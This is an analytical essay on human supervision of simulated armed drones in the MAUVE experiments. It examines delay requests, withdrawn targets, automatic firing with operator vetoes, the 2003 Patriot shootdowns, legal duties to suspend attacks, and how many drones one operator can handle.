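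The statistical evidence for these differences is weaker than the averages suggest. Mitchell and colleagues set their threshold for significance at *p* = 0.05, but in their summary they call two results significant that were just above it: people made more requests in the busy session (*p* = 0.059), and the active group made more than the others (*p* = 0.065). The overall comparison between the four levels gave *p* = 0.096. The manual group made significantly fewer requests than the passive group (*p* = 0.015), but its difference from the active group was just above the threshold (*p* = 0.06). Each of these groups had only three people.

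In Cummings and Mitchell's study, participants often kept requesting a particular delay until the last possible moment instead of giving up on that target to protect their chances at later ones. The researchers attribute the active group's long queues of waiting drones to this habit. Participants also acted as though another request could always make up lost time, and they rarely considered how a delay would affect later targets.

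The active software highlighted future clashes and recommended delays. Its users responded by trying to perfect the whole 15-minute schedule while neglecting what the drones needed at that moment. The manual group, who had no timeline, requested delays only when they were about to miss a deadline, never to spread out their work.

Cummings and colleagues say that the active group lacked stopping rules, meaning criteria for deciding that a plan is good enough. They also describe a vicious circle in which the highlighted conflicts led people to request delays, the requests added to their workload, and the extra work made them rely even more on whatever the display highlighted. Late arrivals were much less prominent on the same timeline, so people often spotted them too late to get a delay.

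Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants overrated their chances of a last-minute approval, because people tend to overestimate very small probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody measured how likely the participants thought approval was.

Asking repeatedly may also have worked better than it appears from the formula. A single request two minutes before the deadline has a 23% chance of success. An operator who asks every ten seconds from then on gets twelve attempts, and if MAUVE's decisions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 82%. Mitchell and colleagues do not specify whether they are independent. If they are, repeated asking was a fairly good way to win a delay, but still a bad way to run a mission, mainly because the operator neglects the other drones. In two minutes, another drone can arrive at its target, wait through both windows and miss its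 shot.

The approval rate also suggests that only some of the requests were last-ditch attempts. On average, 54% of a session's requests succeeded, which is the chance the formula gives a request made almost six minutes before the deadline. The rate did not differ significantly between levels of decision support (*p* = 0.623) or between the quiet and busy sessions (*p* = 0.658).

To help people judge their chances of approval, Brzezinski and Cummings added a bar above the request button in a follow-up with 15 participants. It rated the chances as low for targets in the next five minutes, medium for those five to ten minutes away, and high for those more than ten minutes away. If the formula stayed the same, "low" covered everything from almost no chance to nearly 50%. The bar could discourage late requests in general, but it couldn't show an operator the difference between asking with four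 minutes left and with thirty seconds left.

People who made more requests in the follow-up had lower scores (*r* = −0.55, *p* = 0.002), partly because the score in this calculation deducted five points for every request. The researchers added this penalty because excessive requests in a real operation would clog communications and waste other people's time. Poor performance may also have led to more requests, since an operator who is already doing badly has more deadlines to rescue.

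People who used delay requests to eliminate more late arrivals scored higher (*r* = 0.553, *p* = 0.002), while those who used them to clear up more overlaps between drones scored somewhat lower (*r* = −0.366, *p* = 0.047). Brzezinski and Cummings explain that a late arrival means a certain miss unless somebody acts, whereas an overlap only warns of a busy moment, which the operator may well handle. This suggests that the operator should request a delay only if a drone is going to be late, ask early, and drop the target after a refusal or two.

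### Late attacks in military practice

Crewed aircraft have established procedures for late attacks, and some of them avoid MAUVE's problems. US joint doctrine defines the time on target as the moment when weapons hit, whereas MAUVE uses the term for a 20-second window. In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, a controller gives the pilot a time on target and normally has to clear each attack by saying "cleared hot". A pilot who doesn't hear those words does not release a weapon.

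So far this resembles the three MAUVE levels at which operators fired by hand, where a drone could not fire without a command. But after a missed pass, the controller can approve another attack with a new time, so the target is not necessarily lost. In the meantime, the pilot keeps flying the aircraft and watching its fuel, and will speak up if nobody gives an instruction, whereas a MAUVE drone whose window has closed only keeps circling.

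American and allied aircrews also use the code word "rolex", followed by a number of minutes, to shift the planned timeline by that amount, always counting from the original plan. If a commander announces "rolex plus five" and later "rolex plus ten", the mission is running ten minutes late, not fifteen. Everyone can work out the new times from the same number, and the intervals between attacks don't change.

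MAUVE's request button reschedules one target and leaves the rest of the route unchanged, and the operator doesn't learn the size of the shift until it has happened. Shifting the whole mission would be too drastic when only one of four drones is late. But the button could at least let the operator request a specific delay, such as 30 seconds, and check beforehand that the drone would still reach its next target in time.

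## What if the target is withdrawn or the rules of engagement change?

Mitchell and colleagues use "rules of engagement" in two ways. They mostly mean the fixed conditions under which the arm and fire buttons work. But when they explain why operators need a way to send a waiting drone on, they mean orders from people, which don't control any button and may change so that nobody should now destroy a target already on the list.

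Military usage is closer to this idea of rules as orders, but narrower. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a drafting guide for any country's forces, says that commanders assign missions and tasks through separate operations orders, not through rules of engagement. Strictly speaking, then, taking one target off a drone's list changes the drone's task, while banning all strikes near hospitals changes the rules of engagement.

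A target withdrawal or a rule change can arrive mid-flight and make a planned strike wrong, but a rule change takes more work to apply. A withdrawal identifies one target, whereas a ban on strikes near hospitals might affect several targets on different drones' lists, and the operator has to work out which. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, describes rules of engagement as constantly changing with the conflict. MAUVE tested only how operators responded to withdrawn targets.

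### Why the fire button still works

MAUVE's operators received orders as text in a chat window. Messages from intelligence commanders appeared in red with an alert sound, but they had no effect on the fire button. The software checked the drone's position, the time and whether the weapon was armed, but not whether commanders still wanted the target destroyed.

A withdrawn target therefore remained active until its window closed. A drone would still stop and circle over it, and the arm and fire buttons would become available on schedule. At the super active level, the computer would then arm and fire by itself unless somebody stopped it.

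A designer could close much of this gap by also requiring that the target still be on the approved list before the fire button works. A commander's cancellation would then disable the button, and the operator would only have to reroute the drone. The software would need orders in a form it can process, such as a target number and a status. The check would work less well for a ban on strikes near hospitals, because somebody would still have to judge which targets the ban covers. It also wouldn't help if the link failed or if the operator saw something that commanders didn't know about.

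A message could automatically remove a drone's permission to strike, but a person should have to restore it, because a false authorisation could kill someone.

### Stopping the attack

Suppose a drone reaches a medium-priority target at 12:00:00. Its arming window opens at 12:00:30, and its firing window runs from 12:00:40 to 12:01:00. At 12:00:20, a red message withdraws the target.

The operator reads the message and finds the affected drone. This should be quick if the drone is already circling the target, because a status panel shows each drone's current target. An operator who fires by hand then does not press the fire button. To update the plan, the operator selects the target in the drone's list, presses "Remove Target", and sends the drone on if it is still circling. An operator who finishes by 12:00:35 gains time, because the drone leaves 25 seconds before its window would have closed.

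At the super active level, the computer can arm at 12:00:30 and fire at 12:00:40. The operator therefore has 20 seconds to read the message, find the drone and stop the shot. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a veto box appears beside the drone's timeline and shows the target, the action and a countdown. The operator can veto the action there or remove the target from the route, but an operator who spends those 20 seconds steering another drone around a missile site will be too late. According to Mitchell and colleagues, orders to hold fire usually came shortly before the firing window, so operators often had little time.

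The table shows how the two arrangements handle the same mistakes. It follows from how MAUVE's controls work and does not report results.

| What the operator does after the order | Operator fires by hand | Computer fires unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Is busy with another drone and does nothing | No shot, but the drone keeps circling | The computer strikes the withdrawn target |
| Misses the message and carries on as usual | The operator strikes the withdrawn target | The computer strikes the withdrawn target |
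| Reads the message but stops the wrong drone | A valid target may escape, and the operator may still strike the withdrawn one | A valid target may escape, and the computer strikes the withdrawn one |
| Removes the right target in time | No shot | No shot |

Firing by hand prevents a strike while the operator is busy elsewhere, but an operator who misses the message could still fire out of habit. This is a real danger for someone who has armed and fired at a dozen targets in the past 20 minutes.

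It also does not guarantee that people will wait when they get no reply. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* recounts that the operator had sought authorisation but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy radio traffic, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The system was probably in manual mode, in which case a person fired without the permission they had asked for.

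### Wrong strikes in the experiment

Mitchell and colleagues planned for each participant to face two withdrawn targets in the quiet session and three in the busy one. The actual number varied because an operator who was behind schedule might never get the chance to fire at one. In total, participants struck one withdrawn target in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones.

With 12 participants, that is one wrong strike in 24 planned withdrawals in the quiet sessions (4%) and seven in 36 in the busy ones (19%). The published average and standard deviation show that one participant made two wrong strikes in the busy session and five others made one each, so half of the participants struck at least one target they had been ordered to spare. This is a poor result, given that the orders appeared in red with a sound and participants had been told that compliance mattered more than destroying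 targets.

The difference between the sessions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.034), but the test compared raw counts and did not account for the extra withdrawal in the busy session. If every withdrawal had carried the same independent risk of error, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance that at most one of the eight wrong strikes occurred in the quiet sessions. A faster pace probably causes more wrong strikes, but these numbers are not firm evidence that it does.

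The evidence about automation is much weaker. Most of the busy-session errors occurred at the manual and super active levels, but the four levels did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.878). Mitchell and colleagues still conclude that the manual group had the worst record and that super active operators made more wrong strikes than the passive and active groups. The raw counts match both claims, but seven errors across four groups of three people are too few to rank the designs. They are also too few to show that firing by hand is no safer, since a study this small could easily miss a large benefit.

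It is also unclear how serious these errors were within the simulated mission. The executive summary calls the targets "friendly", but the description of the experiment says only that orders had removed them from the mission. The list of re-planning events doesn't include a cancelled target. The closest item is a target assigned to "a different UAV strike mission". If the targets were removed for that reason, striking one by mistake would be more like doing another unit's job than killing allies.

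Each wrong strike carried a light penalty of 45 points, roughly a twentieth of the points available and the same as for bringing one drone home 45 seconds late. Since an average target was also worth 45 points, striking a withdrawn target lost about as many points as missing a valid one. This makes *W*/*M* equal to 1 in the earlier comparison of defaults, so firing automatically scores better whenever fewer than half of the targets are off limits. A good overall score for automatic firing is therefore little evidence that it is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues write that bombing the wrong target is probably much worse than missing one.

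### Why operators struck withdrawn targets

Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency and automation bias in the super active group. Complacency here means letting the computer fire without watching it closely. Automation bias is the tendency to overlook or disregard information that contradicts a computer's solution. The researchers suggest that operators saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, so they were happy to change routes but reluctant to interfere with firing.

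How operators used the veto box complicates this explanation. Super active operators correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times but used the box for only five of these. For the rest, they commonly removed the target from the route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as evidence that operators understood the situation well and weren't blindly clicking on boxes. The same three people may have been attentive when they cancelled a strike and complacent when they didn't, but the evidence doesn't establish either.

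A simpler explanation is that the box appeared no more than 30 seconds before an action, so an operator who responded to an order earlier than that had no box to click. Removing the target also corrected the route, while a veto stopped only the shot. Mitchell and colleagues do not report how often a box was on the screen when operators removed a target instead, so we can't infer much about trust in the computer from how rarely they used the box.

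Any lapse of attention at this level can lead to a wrong strike, even if the operator isn't complacent. The super active operators took about as long as the manual group to answer commanders' questions, which suggests that they had little attention to spare. Some may have looked away because they trusted the computer, and others because they were busy.

The manual group fired every shot themselves, so bias towards automatic firing cannot explain their errors. The researchers noticed that these operators developed a regular pattern of scanning the screens, much as pilots do, and suggest that it became so automatic that people fired as part of the routine. They also mention the heavy workload and the short notice. Habit is a plausible explanation in such a repetitive task, but it is based on the researchers' observations and participants' comments.

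Tracking operators' eyes would help separate these causes. If operators never looked at the order, they probably need a better alert. If they read it and fired anyway, disabling the button would help more. If they read it and let the computer continue, designers should reconsider automatic firing.

There is also evidence of complacency with a real weapon, the US Army's Patriot missile system. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that long periods of successful operation make crews less vigilant and that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and intervening when it fails. This supports the general worry about vetoes, but months of uneventful watch duty are very different from half an hour of constant activity in MAUVE.

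### The legal duty to stop an attack

International law can require an operator to stop an attack even if no order arrives. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack in any of three situations:

- It becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.
- It becomes apparent that the target has special protection, as a hospital does.
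- It becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined the treaty.

This duty depends on the facts, so it only partly overlaps with orders to withdraw a target. Commanders may withdraw a lawful target because another unit will strike it. But a bus full of civilians may stop beside a target before any commander knows about it, and an operator who sees the bus cannot simply wait for a message withdrawing the target. Cole and colleagues note that some countries' rules accept less incidental harm than the law allows.

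The article does not specify who must become aware of the problem. In practice, the information has to reach someone who can stop the weapon. An interface should therefore show the operator the target area shortly before firing, identify the drone and target in any warning, and provide an obvious way to stop the shot. MAUVE's map showed targets only as symbols, so an operator would not have learned about the bus unless somebody sent a message.

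Under the hold rule, the operator can easily suspend an attack by doing nothing while the bus is there, and the drone can still fire if the bus leaves in time. Removing the target cancels the attack. At the super active level, even a brief suspension requires a veto before the countdown ends. Article 57 doesn't prohibit this arrangement or set a minimum number of seconds, but a design that regularly gave busy operators too little time to stop the attack would be hard to reconcile with the duty.

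MAUVE had no command to call off a weapon after release. Operators of some real weapons, including Patriot, can abort a missile in flight, but this helps only if somebody recognises the mistake quickly. The US Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" for a possible friendly-fire situation. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, commanders saw the danger too late for a "Bittersweet" call to help.

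### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot shot down allied aircraft in two accidents, in March and April 2003, which happened in different ways. Mitchell and colleagues present Patriot as a warning about automatic firing, but they misdate the shootdowns to 2004 and describe them as a single accident.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March GMT). According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars. The criteria for classifying these missiles covered types from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.

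Other safeguards failed too. The Tornado's friend-or-foe identification system did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Both airmen died. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed.

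Afterwards, commanders put the launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that the jet was on a bombing run near Karbala on 2 April and that its pilot died.

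The F/A-18 case is the closer match for MAUVE's super active level, because the computer fired without a separate firing command. Standby was a kind of hold rule that an order to get ready removed. In MAUVE's hand-fired levels, by contrast, arming a weapon did not release it.

The Tornado case is evidence that people can trust a computer too much even when they make the final decision. It is a poor example of a failed veto, because the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, likewise reported that training taught operators to trust the software, and called for more human oversight and control.

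Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft in both cases, and neither involved a withdrawn target. MAUVE's drones, by contrast, had the right targets but no longer had permission to strike them. The shootdowns therefore support concerns about trust in automated weapons, but they don't show how often operators miss a change of orders.

Failing to fire at a valid target may also be much worse in missile defence. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the 2003 war, so two of its 11 engagements, or about 18%, were mistakes. With *p* at 2/11 in the earlier formula, firing by default is better only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. That could well be true when the missile is heading for a crowded base, but a similar claim is harder to argue when the target is fixed and a drone could attack it later.

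After the second shootdown, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific authorisation before every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Requiring approval for each shot by a strike drone circling a fixed target would usually risk only a missed chance to hit the target.

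## How much of arming and firing should be automated?

Requiring a person to release every weapon takes up the operator's time and loses some chances to fire. At MAUVE's super active level, the computer handled all 38 commands to arm and fire, subject to a veto, and the three people who used it did best on most measures. The four levels of support differed in more than who fired, so automatic firing may not be why they did better.

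### How the four levels compared

The table gives the main results from Mitchell and colleagues. Total wait time is the part of a session during which at least one drone needed the operator's attention. Observers rated situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next) from 1 to 5. A longer delay in answering commanders' questions means less spare capacity. Each *p*-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the level of support, or the pace of the session, had no effect.

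| Measure | Average (range) | Best level | Worst level | *p*, between levels | *p*, quiet and busy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score, out of 1,000 | 734 (122 to 1,000) | Super active | Active | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Total wait time, in seconds | 346 (31 to 890) | Super active | Active | 0.018 | below 0.001 |
| Situation awareness | 3.7 (1 to 5) | Super active | Active | 0.112 | 0.002 |
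| Workload, as operators rated it | 63 (38 to 85) | Super active and passive | Active and manual | 0.779 | below 0.001 |
| Spare capacity: delay in answering, in seconds | 37 (21 to 59) | Passive | Manual | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The busier session made all five measures worse. The differences between levels of automation are much less certain, and only those for wait time and spare capacity are significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Performance scores did not differ significantly in the quiet session, but in the busy one the super active group scored significantly higher than the active group (*p* = 0.032), whose software recommended changes to the schedule. Cummings and Mitchell later wrote that the active group did significantly worse than all three others, but in the 2005 report the gap is significant only with the super active group.

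Comparing the other levels with the passive level, which had a plain timeline and firing by hand, is more useful than treating them all as steps of increasing automation. Each comparison isolates a single change, because the manual level removed the timeline, the active level added advice, and the super active level added automatic firing.

Mitchell and colleagues judged the passive level the most dependable of the four. Its users did at least moderately well in human and system performance, had some of the lowest workloads, and tied with the active group for the fewest wrong strikes. But many of them watched the timeline so closely that they neglected the map and flew drones through threat areas.

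### What automatic firing changed

Automatic firing looks less impressive in a direct comparison with the passive level than in the overall ranking. The super active group did not score significantly higher than the passive group, even in the busy session. Its drones spent less time waiting, but that difference was not significant either (*p* = 0.078). The only clear improvement was that drones spent less time waiting while the operator was already dealing with them (*p* = 0.004).

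Some of that improvement follows from how the researchers defined waiting. They counted the time from the opening of the arming window until arming began, plus any time when a drone could fire but had not. A computer that acts as soon as the rules allow adds almost no waiting time. If a person takes three seconds to press each button, 38 commands add up to 114 seconds of waiting, a third of the average total, even if the person's attention never lapses. The true figure would be somewhat lower because the total counts overlapping waits only once. A delay of a few seconds within a 20-second firing window also does no harm.

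The observers' ratings of situation awareness have a similar problem. The researchers scored understanding of the current situation from how often a drone took repeated hits in a threat area without the operator stepping in, and how long drones circled over missed or withdrawn targets. They took two other measures as signs of foresight, namely how many targets the operator missed through inattention and how many changes of plan the operator completed. The super active group scored higher on understanding the current situation, but the groups did not differ on foresight. Because a drone that fires by itself seldom ends up circling over a missed target, some of the super active group's advantage may have come from the computer rather than the operators.

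The statistics behind that advantage are also weaker than they appear. Mitchell and colleagues compared the super active and active groups by ranking their scores and obtained *p* = 0.020. With three people in each group, an exact rank test cannot give a value below 0.05, even if everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other. They probably counted each person's two sessions as if they came from different people.

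It is also unclear which measure of awareness produced the *p*-values. The researchers marked people's answers to the commanders' questions, but dropped that measure because it disagreed with the observers' ratings. Yet in *Operator Scheduling Strategies*, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the same *p*-values to the questions. Whichever measure produced them, the claim that automatic firing makes people more aware needs a better test.

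### Why operators who no longer fired were still busy

The super active group took about as long to answer questions as the manual group, even though being relieved of 38 commands should have left them with more attention to spare. Both groups took longer than the passive and active groups.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who did not arm and fire had to work harder to keep track of what the drones were doing. That fits how a veto works, because the operator still has to know whether each attack is right. The software gives the 38 commands, but the operator has to consider each time whether to stop it.

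The commands were probably a small part of the job. At three seconds each, they would take up about 6% of a 30-minute session. The super active operators still read orders, found the affected drone and repaired its route, all of which take much longer. In the quiet session they answered faster than the manual group, although the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.061). Their advantage disappeared when plans changed more often, as one would expect if those changes caused most of the work.

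Recent work on civilian drones supports this view. According to DroneLife (2026), research from a July 2025 meeting of a group working on multi-aircraft operations found that communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. The group did not study weapons, but strike operators also spend much of a mission reading and answering messages, and automatic firing would not reduce that work.

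Answering speed is also an imperfect measure of spare attention, because many of the questions concerned the schedule. An operator who is about to fire at the next few targets may already have the answer in mind, but one who leaves firing to the computer has to look it up. Some of the super active group's delay may therefore reflect less familiarity with the schedule rather than less spare attention.

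A simpler explanation for the manual group's slowness is that its members had no timeline and had to keep comparing a table of times with the mission clock. They rated their workload about as high in the quiet session as in the busy one. The passive group also fired by hand but answered much faster (*p* = 0.001). On this measure, a better display helped operators more than automatic firing did.

### Why advice made operators worse

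The active level's poor result surprised the researchers, who had expected advice to help. Its users tried to perfect the whole schedule and requested far too many delays, though the software's design strongly encouraged this.

The software highlighted any period in which several drones would be arming, firing or assessing damage at once, and muted the colours of everything else. Operators therefore noticed a possible problem ten minutes ahead before they noticed a drone that needed a command now. It probably also gave unnecessary warnings because it counted damage checks, which run automatically and take up 45 of the 75 seconds that a high-priority target occupies on the timeline.

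The advice was also short-sighted. It suggested moving one drone's attack to resolve a clash, but did not recommend which of the two drones to move or take into account whether the move would cause another clash. The operator had to judge the effect on the rest of the mission, which is the hardest part of the problem for people and the part a computer can do most easily.

Cummings and Mitchell write that clashes predicted within five minutes were very likely to happen, while those predicted 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less likely. The display highlighted both in the same way. Operators knew from training that predictions further ahead were less reliable. They allowed for this in the quiet session, but under pressure they treated all the predicted clashes as equally likely.

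These faults are specific to one piece of software. Mitchell and colleagues note that the active group's results are more likely than the other groups' to depend on how they built MAUVE. A version that showed only the next five minutes, left out damage checks and tested each suggestion against the whole route might do well. The experiment is good evidence that plausible advice can make a busy operator perform worse, but poor evidence that advice in general does.

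### Consent and veto in the Air Force studies

Earlier US Air Force research appears to contradict MAUVE. In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, with one person supervising one, two or four simulated drones. They also varied how reliable the computer's advice was. Management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness.

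Cummings and Mitchell contrast this with the poor results at their active level, which they call the closest match to management by consent. The match is weak because the active software advised on the timetable but never prepared a shot for approval. MAUVE therefore cannot show that consent is a bad way to release weapons.

They also fairly criticize the Air Force work for applying one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission together, which makes it impossible to tell which of these benefited from consent. MAUVE kept the automation of flying and navigation the same for everyone. But its groups were tiny and their training was short, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that expert operators might produce quite different results.

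Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues published a follow-up in Vincenzi's *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004). This time, consent and exception did not differ. People preferred to respond themselves and usually did so before the automation acted.

That behaviour probably explains the result. If an operator always answers before the countdown ends, what the computer would have done at zero doesn't matter. The two designs lead to different outcomes only when the operator is too busy to answer, so an experiment in which people keep up can produce equal results for both and little evidence about which is safer. MAUVE's busy session overloaded people, but it lacked a consent level.

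### How long a veto should last

A veto protects people only if the operator gets to it in time. A simple model gives a sense of the odds. Suppose the operator's delay in reaching a warning varies at random around an average of *m* seconds, with short delays more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). The chance of missing a veto that lasts *T* seconds is then

*P*(missed) = e^(−*T*/*m*).

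| Time to veto | Average delay 15 seconds | Average delay 30 seconds | Average delay 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 51% | 72% | 85% |
| 30 seconds | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| 60 seconds | 2% | 14% | 37% |

These figures are illustrations, since the MAUVE researchers did not publish how long operators took to reach a veto box. Operators took an average of 37 seconds to answer questions, longer than the 30 seconds the box allowed. Questions were their lowest priority, so they should respond faster to warnings about weapons, but a busy operator can easily be occupied elsewhere for half a minute.

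The model also shows why a veto window that works in a quiet test may fail in battle. If a heavier workload raises the average delay from 15 to 60 seconds, the chance of missing a 30-second veto window rises from about one in seven to about three in five.

Displaying the box earlier would help only with problems the operator already knows about. If commanders withdraw a target ten seconds before the shot, the operator has only ten seconds to react, however long the box has been on the screen. The delay needs to start when the order arrives. For instance, the computer could be blocked from firing at any target mentioned in a new message until the operator acknowledges the message. This would be management by exception for routine shots and management by consent when something has changed.

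Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest keeping the super active level for routine work and using a different level of support, or some other safeguard, for critical events. But some critical events are hard for software to recognise. It can easily detect a message with a target number, but a bus stopping beside the target is hard to detect.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

Another approach, adaptive automation, changes the level of automation during the mission, giving the operator more help when workload rises and less when it falls. The trigger can be an event, the operator's performance or a physical sign of strain such as heart rate. Ruff and Calhoun's *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) summarises Air Force experiments in which the computer took over more of the image analysis when people did badly across several tasks.

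People did better on that task with adaptive automation than with a fixed level, and in the first experiment they did better on other tasks too. They also preferred adaptive automation. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, because people performed well with more help and so rarely met the conditions for reducing it. They tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. When the researchers made it easier for the level to fall in a second experiment, performance still improved and people spent more time at lower levels.

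A third experiment casts doubt on the explanation. The level changed in response to performance for some of the 24 participants and at set times for the rest. The two groups performed about equally well. Perhaps the changes kept people alert, whether or not they came when people needed help. Ruff and Calhoun note that the first group had significantly more changes, and recommend a stricter test that matches the changes between pairs of people.

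Operators can also choose the level of automation themselves. When they did, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the screen, perhaps because choosing kept them involved, but they took slightly longer over the images. Their choices depended partly on personality. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people tended to choose one that required their consent. That is a good reason not to let individual operators choose the level for weapons.

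None of these experiments automated weapon release, and adaptive automation would be dangerous there. Giving the computer more decisions as the operator becomes overloaded could be sensible for routing, but with weapons, the system would start firing by itself just when the operator is least able to stop it. It would be safer for the computer to hold fire when the operator stops keeping up.

### Giving the planning to the computer

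Even with MAUVE's advice, operators had to work out a schedule by hand. In later experiments at MIT, the computer did that calculation and people set its goals. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011), one person supervised a simulated team of drones and other vehicles searching for moving targets. The operator decided where to search and which tasks to include. The vehicles then divided the tasks among themselves by a kind of auction, in which each vehicle's bid depended on how much a task would add to the value of its plan.

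The computer could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. It also scheduled refuelling without human input. But the operator had to confirm that a target was hostile and approve each weapon release. MAUVE did not combine highly automated planning with a firm requirement for consent before firing in this way.

Human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but made no significant difference to tasks that depended on fast, precise calculation. The improvement came from decisions such as sending vehicles to areas where a person thought undiscovered targets might be. MAUVE's operators had almost the opposite task, predicting how a 30-second delay would affect four timetables.

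Before the mission, the operator also chose whether each vehicle would spend spare time loitering near its last task or searching for new targets. Either way, the vehicle left when it was time to go to its next task. This was a timed hold, but it applied between tasks, not while a drone waited for permission to fire.

A planner can still work towards the wrong goals. It scores plans with a formula, called an objective function, that gives weight to goals such as speed or the number of targets found. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) let operators change that formula during the mission. Some could choose only one goal at a time, and others could combine several with equal weight. Being able to combine goals gave operators better situation awareness and more spare capacity, and they changed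 the formula less often. They also felt more confident and thought they had done better, but mission performance did not differ significantly.

Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six participants trusted the planner most when they had the most control over its goals. But the plans that scored best on target value and mission time came from a version that gave them no such control. The participants had also been weighing other things, including their own tolerance for risk. So either they made the plans worse, or the score left out something they had good reason to care about. A designer would need to find out which before using a high score to argue for removing the operator.

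### What each division of labour costs

With management by consent, the operator still presses a button for each shot, as in firing by hand, but the computer keeps track of time. It finds the drone that is ready, shows the target and prompts the operator for a decision. The operator doesn't have to watch four timetables, and a waiting drone is less likely to go unnoticed. However, an answer that comes too late means a missed target, and people may start approving the steady stream of requests out of habit.

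Management by exception removes missed shots and routine button presses. In MAUVE, however, it gave operators no more spare capacity than firing by hand, and they had to reach an on-screen box within 30 seconds to prevent a wrong strike. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that it may not be acceptable where a mistaken action would have serious consequences, as with weapons, but could suit reconnaissance. That seems right for strike drones, though not always for missile defence.

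A designer can also automate the steps before firing and leave the firing to a person. If MAUVE's computer armed each weapon when the arming window opened, operators would give 19 commands instead of 38. They could also start later. If a firing window closes at 12:01:00, an operator who arms and fires by hand must begin by 12:00:46 to be sure of finishing. With the weapon already armed, the operator could wait until 12:00:53.

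Saving those seven seconds by arming automatically would leave a drone circling with an armed weapon while its operator is busy elsewhere. The computer should disarm it when the window closes or commanders withdraw the target. Arming alone must never cause the weapon to fire, as making a launcher ready did in the second Patriot shootdown. Having a person give the arming command also provides one more chance to notice that something is wrong, though nobody knows how often that would make a difference.

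Mixing levels of automation can also confuse people. In experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants first assigned tasks to drones and then planned the routes. They did better when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was much more automated, apparently because the mismatch made them lose track of what the computer was handling. People also became complacent when the computer did more, and missed a routing error after a run of correct routes. In one experiment, though, people took longer over routes at a high level of automation because they stopped to check the computer's work.

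A strike drone that flies itself but needs a person to fire has this kind of mixture. The boundary between the drone's tasks and the person's is easier to remember if it is fixed at an obvious point, such as the release of a weapon, than if it runs through the middle of two planning tasks. This is a reason to prefer a fixed rule for firing, but the Air Force experiments did not test it.

A direct test would give everyone the same timeline and vary only how weapons are released. It would have to be much larger than MAUVE, which planned nine withdrawals for each design. The test would need roughly 240 for each design, or about 80 people facing three each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong strikes from 19%, the rate in the busy sessions, to 10%.

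## How many waiting drones can one person supervise?

Published answers range from one drone to more than a hundred. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person handled 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. In later military trials, one person directed a swarm of about 100 robots. Much of the difference comes from how often, and for how long, each vehicle needs the operator's attention.

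### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is an estimate of the largest number of vehicles one person can supervise. Researchers developed it for ground robots, using two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to identify and correct the problem.

After helping one drone, the operator has *NT* seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time to help *NT*/*IT* others. Adding the original drone gives

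*FO* = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

If a drone can operate for 180 seconds without input and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can handle six others in the meantime, so one person can supervise seven drones (a fan-out of seven).

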